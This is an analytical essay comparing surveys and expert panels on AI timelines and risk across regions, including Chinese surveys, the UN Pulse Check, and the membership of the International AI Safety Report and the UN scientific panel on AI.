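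Neither year's check separates Asian-trained authors who work in Asia from those who work abroad. If half of them work abroad and reply at the average rate, those in Asia would have to reply at only 68% of that rate to bring the whole group down to 84%. The true gap in reply rates could be larger or smaller, and the published figures can't rule out a serious shortage of replies from China.

The payment system gives some reason to suspect that response rates differed by country. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents could choose between a gift card, a prepaid card and a charitable donation worth $50, but the options depended on the country their IP address pointed to, and the invitation warned that some countries would have only donations. In an earlier pilot, the organisers offered money to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000,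 and the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate. A donation probably motivates most people less than cash does. AI Impacts doesn't name the countries affected, so it is unclear whether China or India was among them.

### Two other surveys

An earlier attempt to compare groups of experts included one national sample. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled the participants of two sets of conferences, the 100 top authors in AI, and the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the median years by which the Greek researchers, and all four groups together, expected human-level AI:

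| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek association (250 members) | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| All four groups together | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The Greek researchers' median date for a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person was 2050, ten years later than the median for all four groups combined. This doesn't point to a national difference, because Müller and Bostrom's published results give the same median for the top 100 authors. Only about 25 of the Greek researchers replied. The poll's definition was also easier to meet than that of HLMI. The sample is mainly of historical interest and can't support any claim about how Europeans differ from other researchers.

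Baobao Zhang and co-authors ran the other survey in 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues cite its overall medians for the long-run effects of HLMI, including 20% for an extremely good outcome and 2% for an extremely bad one. These overall medians can't confirm or contradict a regional gap, but they can be compared with those from AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were all 5% for an extremely bad outcome. If two surveys of the same conferences can differ by three percentage points on a question like this, a five-point gap between regions is not very large.

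### Why the answers might differ

Age probably does not explain the regional gap, even if researchers trained in Asia are younger and younger researchers expect faster progress. The 2016 regression held constant the number of years since each respondent began a PhD, a fair stand-in for age, and the regional difference remained. Seniority had no detectable effect on timelines in 2016, and neither did time in the field in 2023. Citation counts made no clear difference in either year.

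Field of research also explains little of the gap between regions. The 2016 paper compares its overall median of 2057, which combined all regions, with the results of a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave a median of 2061 and roboticists 2065. Those dates span eight years, while the regions were 44 years apart. In 2023, HLMI forecasts from respondents who had published at the four newly added venues differed by about three months from those of respondents who had published at the two original conferences. Specialities within machine learning could still matter. People who work on computer vision may expect faster progress than theorists, and Asian universities may train more of them. No published comparison of the regional answers takes speciality into account.

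The regional gap may partly reflect interest in the subject. In AI Impacts' tables, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction question, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. They also gave 15% to an extremely good outcome, against 10%. Both differences are close to those between the Asian and North American groups. If more of the Asian-trained respondents had thought hard about advanced AI, that alone could produce much of the regional pattern on outcomes. Grace and colleagues report the two comparisons separately, so their results don't show whether the regional gap remains among people with the same level of interest.

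Respondents in different regions may also use probabilities differently. Someone who avoids very low probabilities would give HLMI a higher chance of arriving within ten years, so the fitted curve would cross 50% sooner. They would also give a higher probability of extinction. This can't be the whole explanation, because a general habit should affect every question, and the regions agreed on truck drivers and on the "extremely bad" outcome. It could still matter on questions where respondents have little evidence, such as those about a machine that can do everything.

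Half of the 2023 respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. If the regional gap comes from how people use probabilities, it should be larger in the first group. Grace and colleagues have not published either group's results by region, but they have released the anonymised responses, so the comparison may be possible.

The surveys measured nothing that would test whether culture explains the regional gap. A cultural explanation would have to account for why people trained in Asia were more hopeful about the long run and also gave a higher median for extinction. General enthusiasm for technology would explain only the hopefulness. A belief that AI will have larger effects of every kind would explain both, but it nearly restates the result. The gap was still there in 2022 and 2023, so it is unlikely to be due to a single event, such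 as the defeat of the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. That match took place in March 2016, two months before the first survey opened, and may have made a stronger impression in East Asia than elsewhere.

The "Asia" group covers several cultures, since it includes people who studied in China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, among other places. The 2016 paper gives figures for only the few countries with the most respondents, and the 2023 results are not broken down by country.

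Migration makes all of these explanations harder to test. According to the 2016 paper, many of its Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia, although its abstract describes them only as "Asian respondents". Sheehan and Zhuang's figures for Chinese-trained researchers in the United States show how common such moves were.

Emigrating to work on AI could be related to a researcher's views in two ways. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to move abroad to build it, so emigrants may have shorter timelines than the classmates who stayed. In that case, the surveys exaggerate how far researchers in Asia differ from Americans. But emigrants may also adopt their colleagues' opinions. A researcher who has spent ten years in Toronto may now have views similar to those of Canadian researchers, in which case the surveys understate the difference.

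Separating the effect of upbringing or education from that of the workplace would require at least three groups: people who trained and work in Asia, people who trained in Asia and work in North America, and people who trained and work in North America. Upbringing or education would be the more likely cause if the emigrants answered like those who stayed in Asia, and the workplace would be if they answered like their North American colleagues. AI Impacts reports only where people trained, which merges the first two groups.

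The 30-year figure from 2016 and the 10% figure from 2023 are weak evidence of what researchers in Beijing, Bangalore or Seoul expect. These surveys include someone who studied, trained and works in China only if that person has published at an international conference and answered an email from abroad. Learning what such researchers expect requires surveys that recruit them where they work.

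## What surveys carried out in China found

Few surveys have recruited AI researchers inside China. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, has led two of these, and two other researchers have surveyed students at the country's most prestigious universities. None of the three surveys asked for a probability of catastrophe, so their results can't simply replace the estimates that missing Chinese experts would have given in an international panel.

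### Dangerous but worth building

Zeng and his colleague Kang Sun ran the larger of his surveys from May to July 2021 and published it in 2023 as *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. They posted 13 questions online and shared them through WeChat, China's main messaging app, so that anyone could answer, and collected 1,032 valid responses. Most of the questions were about "strong AI", which they defined as AI that matches or surpasses humans in every aspect of intelligence.

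Most respondents did not work on AI. About 14% were AI scholars and 15% worked in AI development, together roughly 300 people. The rest came from other natural sciences (27%), the humanities and social sciences (5%) and other occupations (38%). Zeng and Sun also invited experts through three Chinese professional societies and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. The 63 who took part held fellowships or similar honours, so they are the survey's closest equivalent to a panel of prominent experts.

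Of all respondents, 68% said that strong AI poses an existential risk to humans, and 77% said that it should be developed. In the honoured group, the figures were 72% and 79%. These differences are tiny for such a small group: 72% fits 44 of its 61 members, compared with about 42 at the overall rate. Zeng and Sun also found that people outside AI were more likely to see an existential risk than people in the field, so the figure for AI researchers alone was probably below 68%.

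If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that people should develop it. In the written answers, the most common benefit mentioned was higher productivity, and the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable.

### Why 68% is not a probability

The 68% is the share of people who answered yes, so readers can infer very little from it about how likely any of them thought a catastrophe was. Someone can reasonably say that strong AI "poses a risk" whether they put the chance at 2% or 60%.

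Suppose everyone says yes if they think the chance is at least 1%. Those who said yes could all think the chance is exactly 1%, or they could all be certain of disaster, so the average probability across the whole sample could be anything from about 0.7% to about 69%. In practice, people also differ in how large a chance they would call a risk, and the question did not specify one.

Another answer suggests that many respondents thought the probability of catastrophe was fairly low. About 69% said that strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans, so at least 37% of respondents must have said both that it can and that it poses an existential risk. These people presumably thought catastrophe was possible but did not expect it.

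The question also seems to be conditional on strong AI existing, so a respondent who thinks nobody will ever build it could still say that it would be dangerous. AI Impacts' extinction question has no such condition, so its respondents have to account for the chance that the technology is never built. The median of 10% among its Asian-trained respondents in 2023 is therefore compatible with Zeng and Sun's 68%, as a median of 2% or 30% would also be.

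### Are Chinese timelines later?

Zeng and Sun suggest that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI later than researchers abroad do. In the AI Impacts surveys, people trained in Asia gave earlier dates than others, but much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from a mistaken comparison.

Respondents chose one date from a list. The most popular choice was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun add up everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120", and find that 89% expected strong AI to arrive eventually. They compare this with Toby Walsh's survey, in which the typical AI expert saw a 90% chance of HLMI by 2109 and the typical roboticist by 2118. The two percentages aren't comparable, because Walsh's 90% is a probability of HLMI by a given year, not a share of respondents.

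*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's participants thought strong AI would appear only after 2120. That can't be right if 2050 was the most popular answer.

Without this comparison, the gap is much smaller. The most popular date, 2050, is only four years later than the date by which Asian-trained respondents in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI. The popularity of "after 2120" still suggests that a sizeable group had very long timelines. Zeng and Sun do not calculate a median, so it is hard to say how far apart the two samples are.

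Differences in definition probably explain much of the remaining difference. Some respondents argued that strong AI is impossible because machines can't have consciousness or emotions, but HLMI requires neither. The survey also encouraged people to compare AI with animals by asking which animal's level "autonomous AI", meaning AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment, would reach by 2030. In the honoured group, 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% the rat and 5% (three people) humans. A respondent who chose the fruit fly could still have expected AI to take over a lot of office work.

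The large number of non-experts is a weaker explanation. About 12% of the AI scholars and developers chose no date, compared with 11% of the whole sample, so removing the non-experts would not obviously make the dates earlier. Migration may matter more, since Zeng and Sun recruited in China, while AI Impacts' Asian-trained group includes many emigrants.

Asian-trained researchers gave earlier dates than others in both 2016 and 2022, so the year of the survey can't explain the difference. The answers are a poor guide to current opinion, though, because Zeng and Sun's respondents gave them more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

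The survey allows one fairer comparison with experts abroad, because both results are shares of respondents. More than 76% of its AI scholars and developers thought strong AI could be achieved. Zeng and Sun cite a 2016 poll of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 75% thought the same of superintelligence. The definitions differ slightly, but the Chinese researchers do not appear to have been more sceptical.

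### Large-model researchers and the pause letter

Zeng's second survey reached some of the people international panels find hardest to recruit. In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng's team put the proposal to people across China in an anonymous online questionnaire and received 566 responses by 4 April. The results appear in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by CLAI and CAIEG, the two research centres that Zeng directs.

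About 33% supported a pause, including 6% who wanted it to cover all large models, while 31% opposed it and 30% thought it would have no effect. Opposition was higher among researchers working on large models, at 46%. The published percentages are consistent with a group of about 70 such researchers, which is small, but LEAP had only a few people from frontier developers of any nationality.

Among these large-model researchers, 81% supported a mandatory "ethics, safety, and governance framework" for every large model used in social services, compared with 91% of the whole sample. This shows that people can oppose a pause and still support regulation, but the proposal was easy to support because it did not specify what the framework would require or cost.

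Some supporters of a pause wrote that AI might enslave or destroy humanity. CLAI and CAIEG do not report how many wrote this, and they did not ask respondents how likely they thought it was.

### Students in Beijing

Corvino and Li ran their survey in April 2024 through "Treehole", a pair of online forums open only to current students at Tsinghua University and Peking University. They paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80) through WeChat and excluded anyone whose stated university or IP address identified them as an outsider. They received 1,028 valid responses. According to their summary, 510 came from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University, but their methods section reverses these figures.

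The students are not AI experts, so the results should not go into any average of expert opinion. The results are useful mainly because some of the students will go on to work in Chinese laboratories and ministries, and because Corvino and Li borrowed several questions from American polls.

80% of respondents agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed. Corvino and Li compare this with a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 78% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey in which 69% of the general public in China saw more benefit than risk.

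People who know the technology well may share this optimism regardless of nationality. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of the AI researchers in the University College London survey thought the risks outweighed the benefits, close to the 7.5% of students who expected more harm than good. Among the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater. Comparing elite Chinese students with ordinary American adults may therefore exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

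The same problem affects the comparison on pausing AI. The American figures below come from 2023 polls of adults that Corvino and Li cite.

| Poll | Respondents | Support a pause | Oppose a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAI and CAIEG, 2023 | 566 people in China | 33% | 31% |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | 51% | 25% |

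Support was at least 16 percentage points higher in the United States. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since Rethink Priorities told its respondents that technology leaders had signed the open letter. The students also answered a year later, when the letter was no longer news. But American concern has not faded since. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

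The students' views on existential risk from AI depended heavily on what they were comparing it with. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI lowest when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. But when the students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

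When asked directly, only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. Zeng and Sun's 68% is four times as high. One reason may be that Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI, whereas Corvino and Li asked about AI in general, and only half of their students thought AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. Even if all the students who saw a threat were in that half, they would make up only about 35% of it. The assumption that strong AI exists may therefore explain perhaps a third of the difference. The rest could come from the different samples, the three years between the surveys, or the wording, since Corvino and Li asked how worried people were and offered a neutral answer.

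Two Chinese samples differ by 51 points, so quoting either figure as "the Chinese view" would be misleading. The difference is also far larger than the regional gaps in the AI Impacts surveys, where everyone answered the same questions.

### No newer probability

A brief search in Chinese and English found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked AI researchers in China for a probability of catastrophe. One may exist, perhaps unpublished or internal to a company. The University College London survey is the closest, but few of its respondents worked in China and it did not ask for probabilities.

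O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left out questions that ask researchers to forecast a catastrophe. They argue that such questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain they are. The objection is reasonable, but published estimates of extinction risk are probabilities, and nobody can use answers about what people worry about most to calculate how including Chinese researchers would change those estimates.

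### What respondents may hold back

Chinese respondents may avoid answers that could get them into trouble, a problem Corvino and Li raise. They did not publish names, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid, and some may have doubted that their answers would stay private. Zeng's surveys were anonymous, which probably helped, although respondents still had to trust researchers at a state academy.

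The pressure would not affect every question equally. Chinese leaders treat AI as a key technology for the country's development, so "strong AI should be developed" was a safe answer in 2021. Saying that strong AI might escape human control was probably not very risky either, since the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that year requiring AI to always remain under human control.

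Corvino and Li were most concerned about their questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States. On regulation, 85% of students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, which is the answer the government would like to hear. Corvino and Li point out that support was also high (82%) in an American poll, where respondents had no reason to fear the authorities. But other American polls they cite found 55% and 70%, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

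The students' answers on surveillance are better evidence of candour. Surveillance is a sensitive subject in China, yet 27% chose surveillance and loss of privacy as their greatest concern about AI. The question did not mention the state, so they may have had companies in mind, but students who were very anxious about their answers could easily have picked misinformation instead.

People also censor themselves selectively in public. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu breaks off a passage about AI leading to communism because he worries that it "won't clear the censors", but he writes freely in the same post that AI will soon match his own work and that competition forces him to keep building it. His case suggests that researchers may get frank answers about AI's dangers more easily than about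 politics, though one blogger can't establish how common this is.

The politically safe answer to a survey question can also change quickly. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fearmongering", as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, according to a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*. The article did not call for a slowdown. A researcher in Beijing surveyed today might therefore feel freer to admit fearing extinction than to support a pause. Both Chinese surveys about a pause predate these statements.

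Researchers can measure this kind of caution with methods such as the list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with. A random half of them see a list that also includes the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with that statement, without revealing anyone's answer. None of the three teams reports using such a check.

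Self-selection may have distorted the results at least as much as caution did. All three surveys relied on volunteers, and their response rates are unknown because nobody counted how many people saw the link. People who find strong AI exciting or frightening were more likely to open a questionnaire about it.

Zeng's own network may have added to this. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that he signed both the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Huang Tiejun, who helped recruit participants for the 2021 survey, co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) with Liu, Zhang and colleagues. This Chinese-language paper warns that humanity may face major safety risks once such systems exist. Colleagues of people with these views may be more worried than other Chinese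 researchers. Caution would tend to lower the share of respondents who admit to seeing an existential risk, while recruiting such colleagues would tend to raise it. The data don't show which effect was larger.

### Famous scientists as a substitute for a sample

Because there are so few surveys, foreign readers often judge Chinese opinion by what prominent scientists say, and the best-known of them are unusually outspoken. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

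*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan helped build it. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents, so they drew on more than the scientists' speeches.

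Public statements do show that a scientist of Yao's standing can warn of human extinction publicly in Shanghai and remain influential. They also show that the concern is not meant only for foreign audiences, since the paper by Liu and colleagues appeared in a Chinese engineering journal four years before the association existed. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts behind the association "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks.

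Their views don't show how many other researchers agree with them. Singer and colleagues trace the concern back to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and describe the association as representing a "minority position" in Chinese AI policy. That description is about policy circles, so it doesn't establish what most engineers think. Counting statements would also count some people several times. Yao and Xue co-wrote an article on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science* and signed statements from the same series of international dialogues, while Zeng signed the extinction statement and contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Even 50 different signatories would be about 0.1% of the 51,000 active AI researchers that Digital Science counts in China.

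Writers can reach opposite conclusions depending on whom they quote. MIRI, a Californian institute that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, finds encouraging signs in statements by Zeng, Xue and a few others. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says many people in China see doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western. Both could be accurate about the people they cover, but neither can show what percentage of Chinese researchers hold either view.

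Statements in English are especially likely to mislead because the scientists who make them are often speaking to foreigners on China's behalf. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represents China abroad and that its website appeared to exist only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

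## Surveys of Global South experts and panels with seats shared among countries

In May 2024 the United Nations surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries, and half of the experts were nationals of non-Western countries. The UN technology envoy's office ran the survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, for the Secretary-General's temporary High-level Advisory Body on AI, which published the results in an annex to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Because 67 respondents were African, the Pulse Check can report African answers separately, which none of the international surveys described above does.

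The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI both limit how many seats each country can have. But they publish agreed text, which is much harder to compare with a survey.

### Who answered the Pulse Check

The envoy's office first invited its own contacts and those of the advisory body, including people who had joined the body's expert consultations. While the survey was open, from 13 to 25 May, the office kept inviting people from regions often missing from discussions of AI, using referrals and regional networks. This seems to have worked, as the respondents included 67 people from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean and 13 from Eastern Europe. By comparison, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had two or three people from Africa.

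An obvious weakness of the method is that everyone invited was known to the UN or to someone the UN knew. The annex doesn't give the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate, and it doesn't name the language of the questionnaire. The advisory body calls the sample "strong, balanced"; the balance is in nationality and gender, which both split roughly in half.

"The West" here means the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. Japan, South Korea and Singapore fall into the Asia-Pacific group with India and China, so the non-Western half of the sample is not equivalent to the Global South. The annex has no separate results for low- and middle-income countries. It gives a few national counts, such as 16 respondents from India, 14 from China and 11 from South Africa, but all are too small for national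 estimates.

The regional figures also classify respondents by nationality. Of the 173 non-Western respondents, 38 lived in Western countries, while 15 Westerners lived elsewhere, so counting by residence raises the Western share from 50% to 57%. Lin, the hypothetical researcher in California, would count as Chinese in this survey if she had kept her Chinese citizenship.

About three-quarters of both Western and non-Western respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of technology. Technical expertise in training or developing AI was less common, reported by 127 respondents (39% of non-Western and 34% of Western ones). In expertise, the sample is thus closer to the Delphi study's than to those of the AI Impacts surveys.

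### What worried them

The main question was how concerned respondents were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. They answered from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), once for AI harms overall and once for each of 14 kinds of harm. Other questions covered the pace of technical change and adoption, and respondents could add written comments.

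Overall, 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned. The most common concern was damage to the information people rely on, for example through disinformation or impersonation (78%), followed by the use of AI by states in armed conflict (75%), inequality caused by concentrated control of the technology (74%) and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors (72%). Only 42% were concerned or very concerned about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, a category that includes loss of human control, and 38%, the lowest share, about unintended interactions among AI systems.

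The table shows average scores for seven of the 14 harms. It leaves out Eastern Europe because of its 13 respondents.

| Harm | West (175) | Africa (67) | Latin America and Caribbean (30) | Asia-Pacific (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information | 4.28 | 4.23 | 4.03 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.45 | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| Inequality from control of AI | 4.06 | 4.29 | 4.20 | 4.02 |
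| Discrimination | 3.79 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 3.74 |
| Wrong information in critical fields, such as misdiagnosis | 3.53 | 4.03 | 3.71 | 3.87 |
| Harm to workers | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.96 | 3.37 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 2.95 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where Western respondents gave loss of control lower scores than respondents from Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific, whose averages were almost identical. If loss of control were mainly a Western worry, as people sometimes claim, Western respondents should have given it the highest scores.

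Many of the other gaps are small enough to be noise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is plausible on a five-point scale, chance could easily produce a gap of less than roughly 0.23 between the Western and non-Western halves. Three of the 14 gaps are bigger than that: wrong information in critical fields (0.35), unintended autonomous actions (0.34) and corporate uses that harm customers (0.29). The respondents were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The annex also gives an average of 3.98 for overall concern, but its own percentages work out to 3.89.

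Scores differed more by gender than by geography. Averaged over the 14 harms, women's scores were 0.35 points higher than men's, while non-Western scores were 0.13 points higher than Western ones. For these questions, a shortage of women on a panel would skew its average score more than an equally large shortage of non-Western experts. The two effects are easy to tell apart because the Western and non-Western halves had almost the same mix of men and women.

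### Nearly the same order

When the 14 harms in the Pulse Check are ranked by average score, the Western and non-Western lists have the same four harms at the top and the same three at the bottom. The rank correlation between the lists is 0.93, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. These results give only weak support to critics of Western panels, who often expect a broader panel to produce different priorities.

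Some of the rankings differ by region. Western respondents ranked damage to information first and armed conflict third, and non-Western respondents did the reverse. Discrimination ranked third among African respondents but sixth among Western ones. Harm to workers ranked eighth in Latin America and the Caribbean and twelfth in the West, although with 30 respondents, a few people could account for that difference.

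Non-Western respondents also gave higher scores than Western ones for 12 of the 14 harms. Either they were more worried or they tend to choose higher numbers on a scale. Subtracting the average gap of 0.13 from the gap for each harm removes any such general tendency. Non-Western respondents are then still about 0.2 points more worried about misdiagnosis and about autonomous actions, and almost 0.3 points less worried about information. But non-Western regions differed from one another. Africans had the highest overall concern of any region (4.26), and people from Asia-Pacific had the lowest (3.79), below the West (3.93).

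The Pulse Check is much worse at showing whether a broader panel would *add* risks, because respondents could only rate harms on a list the organisers wrote, which left out human extinction. They could mention other things in the written answers, including which groups they most feared for. Of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer, 46 named the Global South and 43 named marginalised communities. The annex doesn't split those answers by region, so it is unclear whether the people who named the Global South were from there.

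The 18-month limit probably explains much of the low score for autonomous actions. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI in 2040 could still have answered "not concerned" in 2024. The extinction question in the AI Impacts surveys set no such limit, so its results don't conflict with a low rank in the Pulse Check. The 18 months ended in November 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since the survey, so the scores are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

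Malicious use and misinformation also came near the top in the University College London survey, although it asked different questions. That survey set no time limit, and about a fifth of its respondents were in low- and middle-income countries.

### Asking people who know the place

In August 2024 the envoy's office ran a second survey, on the benefits of AI. It invited more than 1,000 people and received 121 answers from 38 countries, a response rate of at most 12%. Just over half the respondents were non-Western.

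This survey handled local knowledge better than most. It had separate questions about high- and upper-middle-income countries and about poorer ones, and only the 78 people who said they knew the poorer countries answered the questions about them. Fifty-one of these respondents were non-Western. The poorer group includes India and Nigeria but not China, Brazil or South Africa, which are upper-middle-income countries.

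Respondents rated how much they expected AI to contribute over the next three years, from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (a transformative one). The averages were lower for poorer countries on every topic:

| Expected contribution in three years | High- and upper-middle-income countries | Lower-middle- and low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| Economic activity | 2.96 | 2.40 |
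| Health | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| Education | 2.67 | 2.11 |

Overlapping but not identical groups answered the two sets of questions, so part of each gap could come from who answered. Still, the gaps are large compared with those in the Pulse Check. The place a question is about may matter more than where the respondent comes from, and a forecast about "AI adoption" that doesn't specify a country could mean quite different things to respondents in Nairobi and Boston.

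The organisers also asked respondents for the date by which they saw a 50% chance of AI having a major impact, which is similar to the timeline questions in other expert surveys. The survey's annex does not include the answers, which would have been a rare set of dates from a mostly non-Western panel.

### A seat for every country at the summit

The International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments, came out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Each of the 30 nations invited to the summit can nominate one person to the report's Expert Advisory Panel, as can the UN, the OECD and the European Union. This follows the equal-seats standard of fairness, so China and Rwanda get one seat each, but it applies only to the countries that Britain invited.

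The latest edition, published in February 2026, lists nominees from 29 countries (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*; Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The United States is not among them, although a Commerce Department lawyer held the American seat in July 2025. The lack of an American nominee is the opposite of LEAP's problem. Three of the 29 countries are in Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three are in Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico).

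Many of the nominees work for the governments that chose them. The July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page names 28 country nominees, and at least 14 held posts in ministries, government agencies or leaders' offices. Kenya's nominee was a deputy director in the ICT ministry, and Nigeria's was an adviser to the communications minister. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics, including China's Yi Zeng, who led two of the Chinese surveys. Officials can know a great deal about AI, but a minister's adviser would find it awkward to contradict the minister, and readers can't tell from the list whether a member is giving a personal judgment or a national position.

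It isn't clear how much influence a seat on the panel gives a country. The panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writers decided what to do with it. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, including the lead writers and chapter leads, and give an employer for 31. Thirty of those 31 work for organisations in North America or Europe, and the other works for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. Some of the writers probably grew up elsewhere, and the drafts also went to 24 senior advisers, four of whom work in Brazil, Chile or China. African and Indian organisations were among the outside reviewers. But someone in Nairobi who wanted a risk to have its own chapter would have had to persuade writers who mostly work in North America and Europe.

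The 2026 edition also covers a narrower subject. It leaves out bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say they made this change after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Discrimination had one of the highest scores among African respondents to the Pulse Check. Its absence from the 2026 edition reflects the report's narrower scope and is not evidence that nominees from 29 countries thought it unimportant.

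The new edition's scenarios and forecasts are more specific than the old edition's, and draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. Although the report has advisers from 29 countries, its numbers may therefore partly reflect the views of LEAP's mostly North American panel.

### Forty members from 37 countries

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality or affiliation, and the members must include people from all five UN regions. An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the panel's FAQ. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, giving "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

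The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members (20%) are African, a far larger share than in LEAP's target.

Several members, however, work outside their countries of nationality. The Senegalese member is at Princeton, the Nigerian at Dalhousie University in Canada, the Egyptian at ETH Zürich and the Iranian at Carnegie Mellon. The member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches in St. Louis, Missouri. Eight of the 40 members hold posts at American universities, although only two are listed as American. The cap of two members per nationality therefore does little to limit how many work at any one country's institutions.

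Whether it matters that a member has emigrated depends on what the seats are for. A Nigerian professor in Canada may know more about Nigerian hospitals than anyone else on the panel, and some members clearly keep ties to both places. Tegawendé Bissyandé, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But emigrants may also take on their colleagues' views, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

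Members' employers could matter as much as their countries. Four members of the UN's AI panel have their main job at a large American technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. One of them, the Ethiopian member, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. He counts toward the African total by nationality and country of work, and toward the American total by employer.

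Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN cannot review or approve their findings. Countries disagreed about this arrangement. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the panel. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel's design protects its members from pressure, but the Ugandan member's agreement to a sentence doesn't commit Uganda to it.

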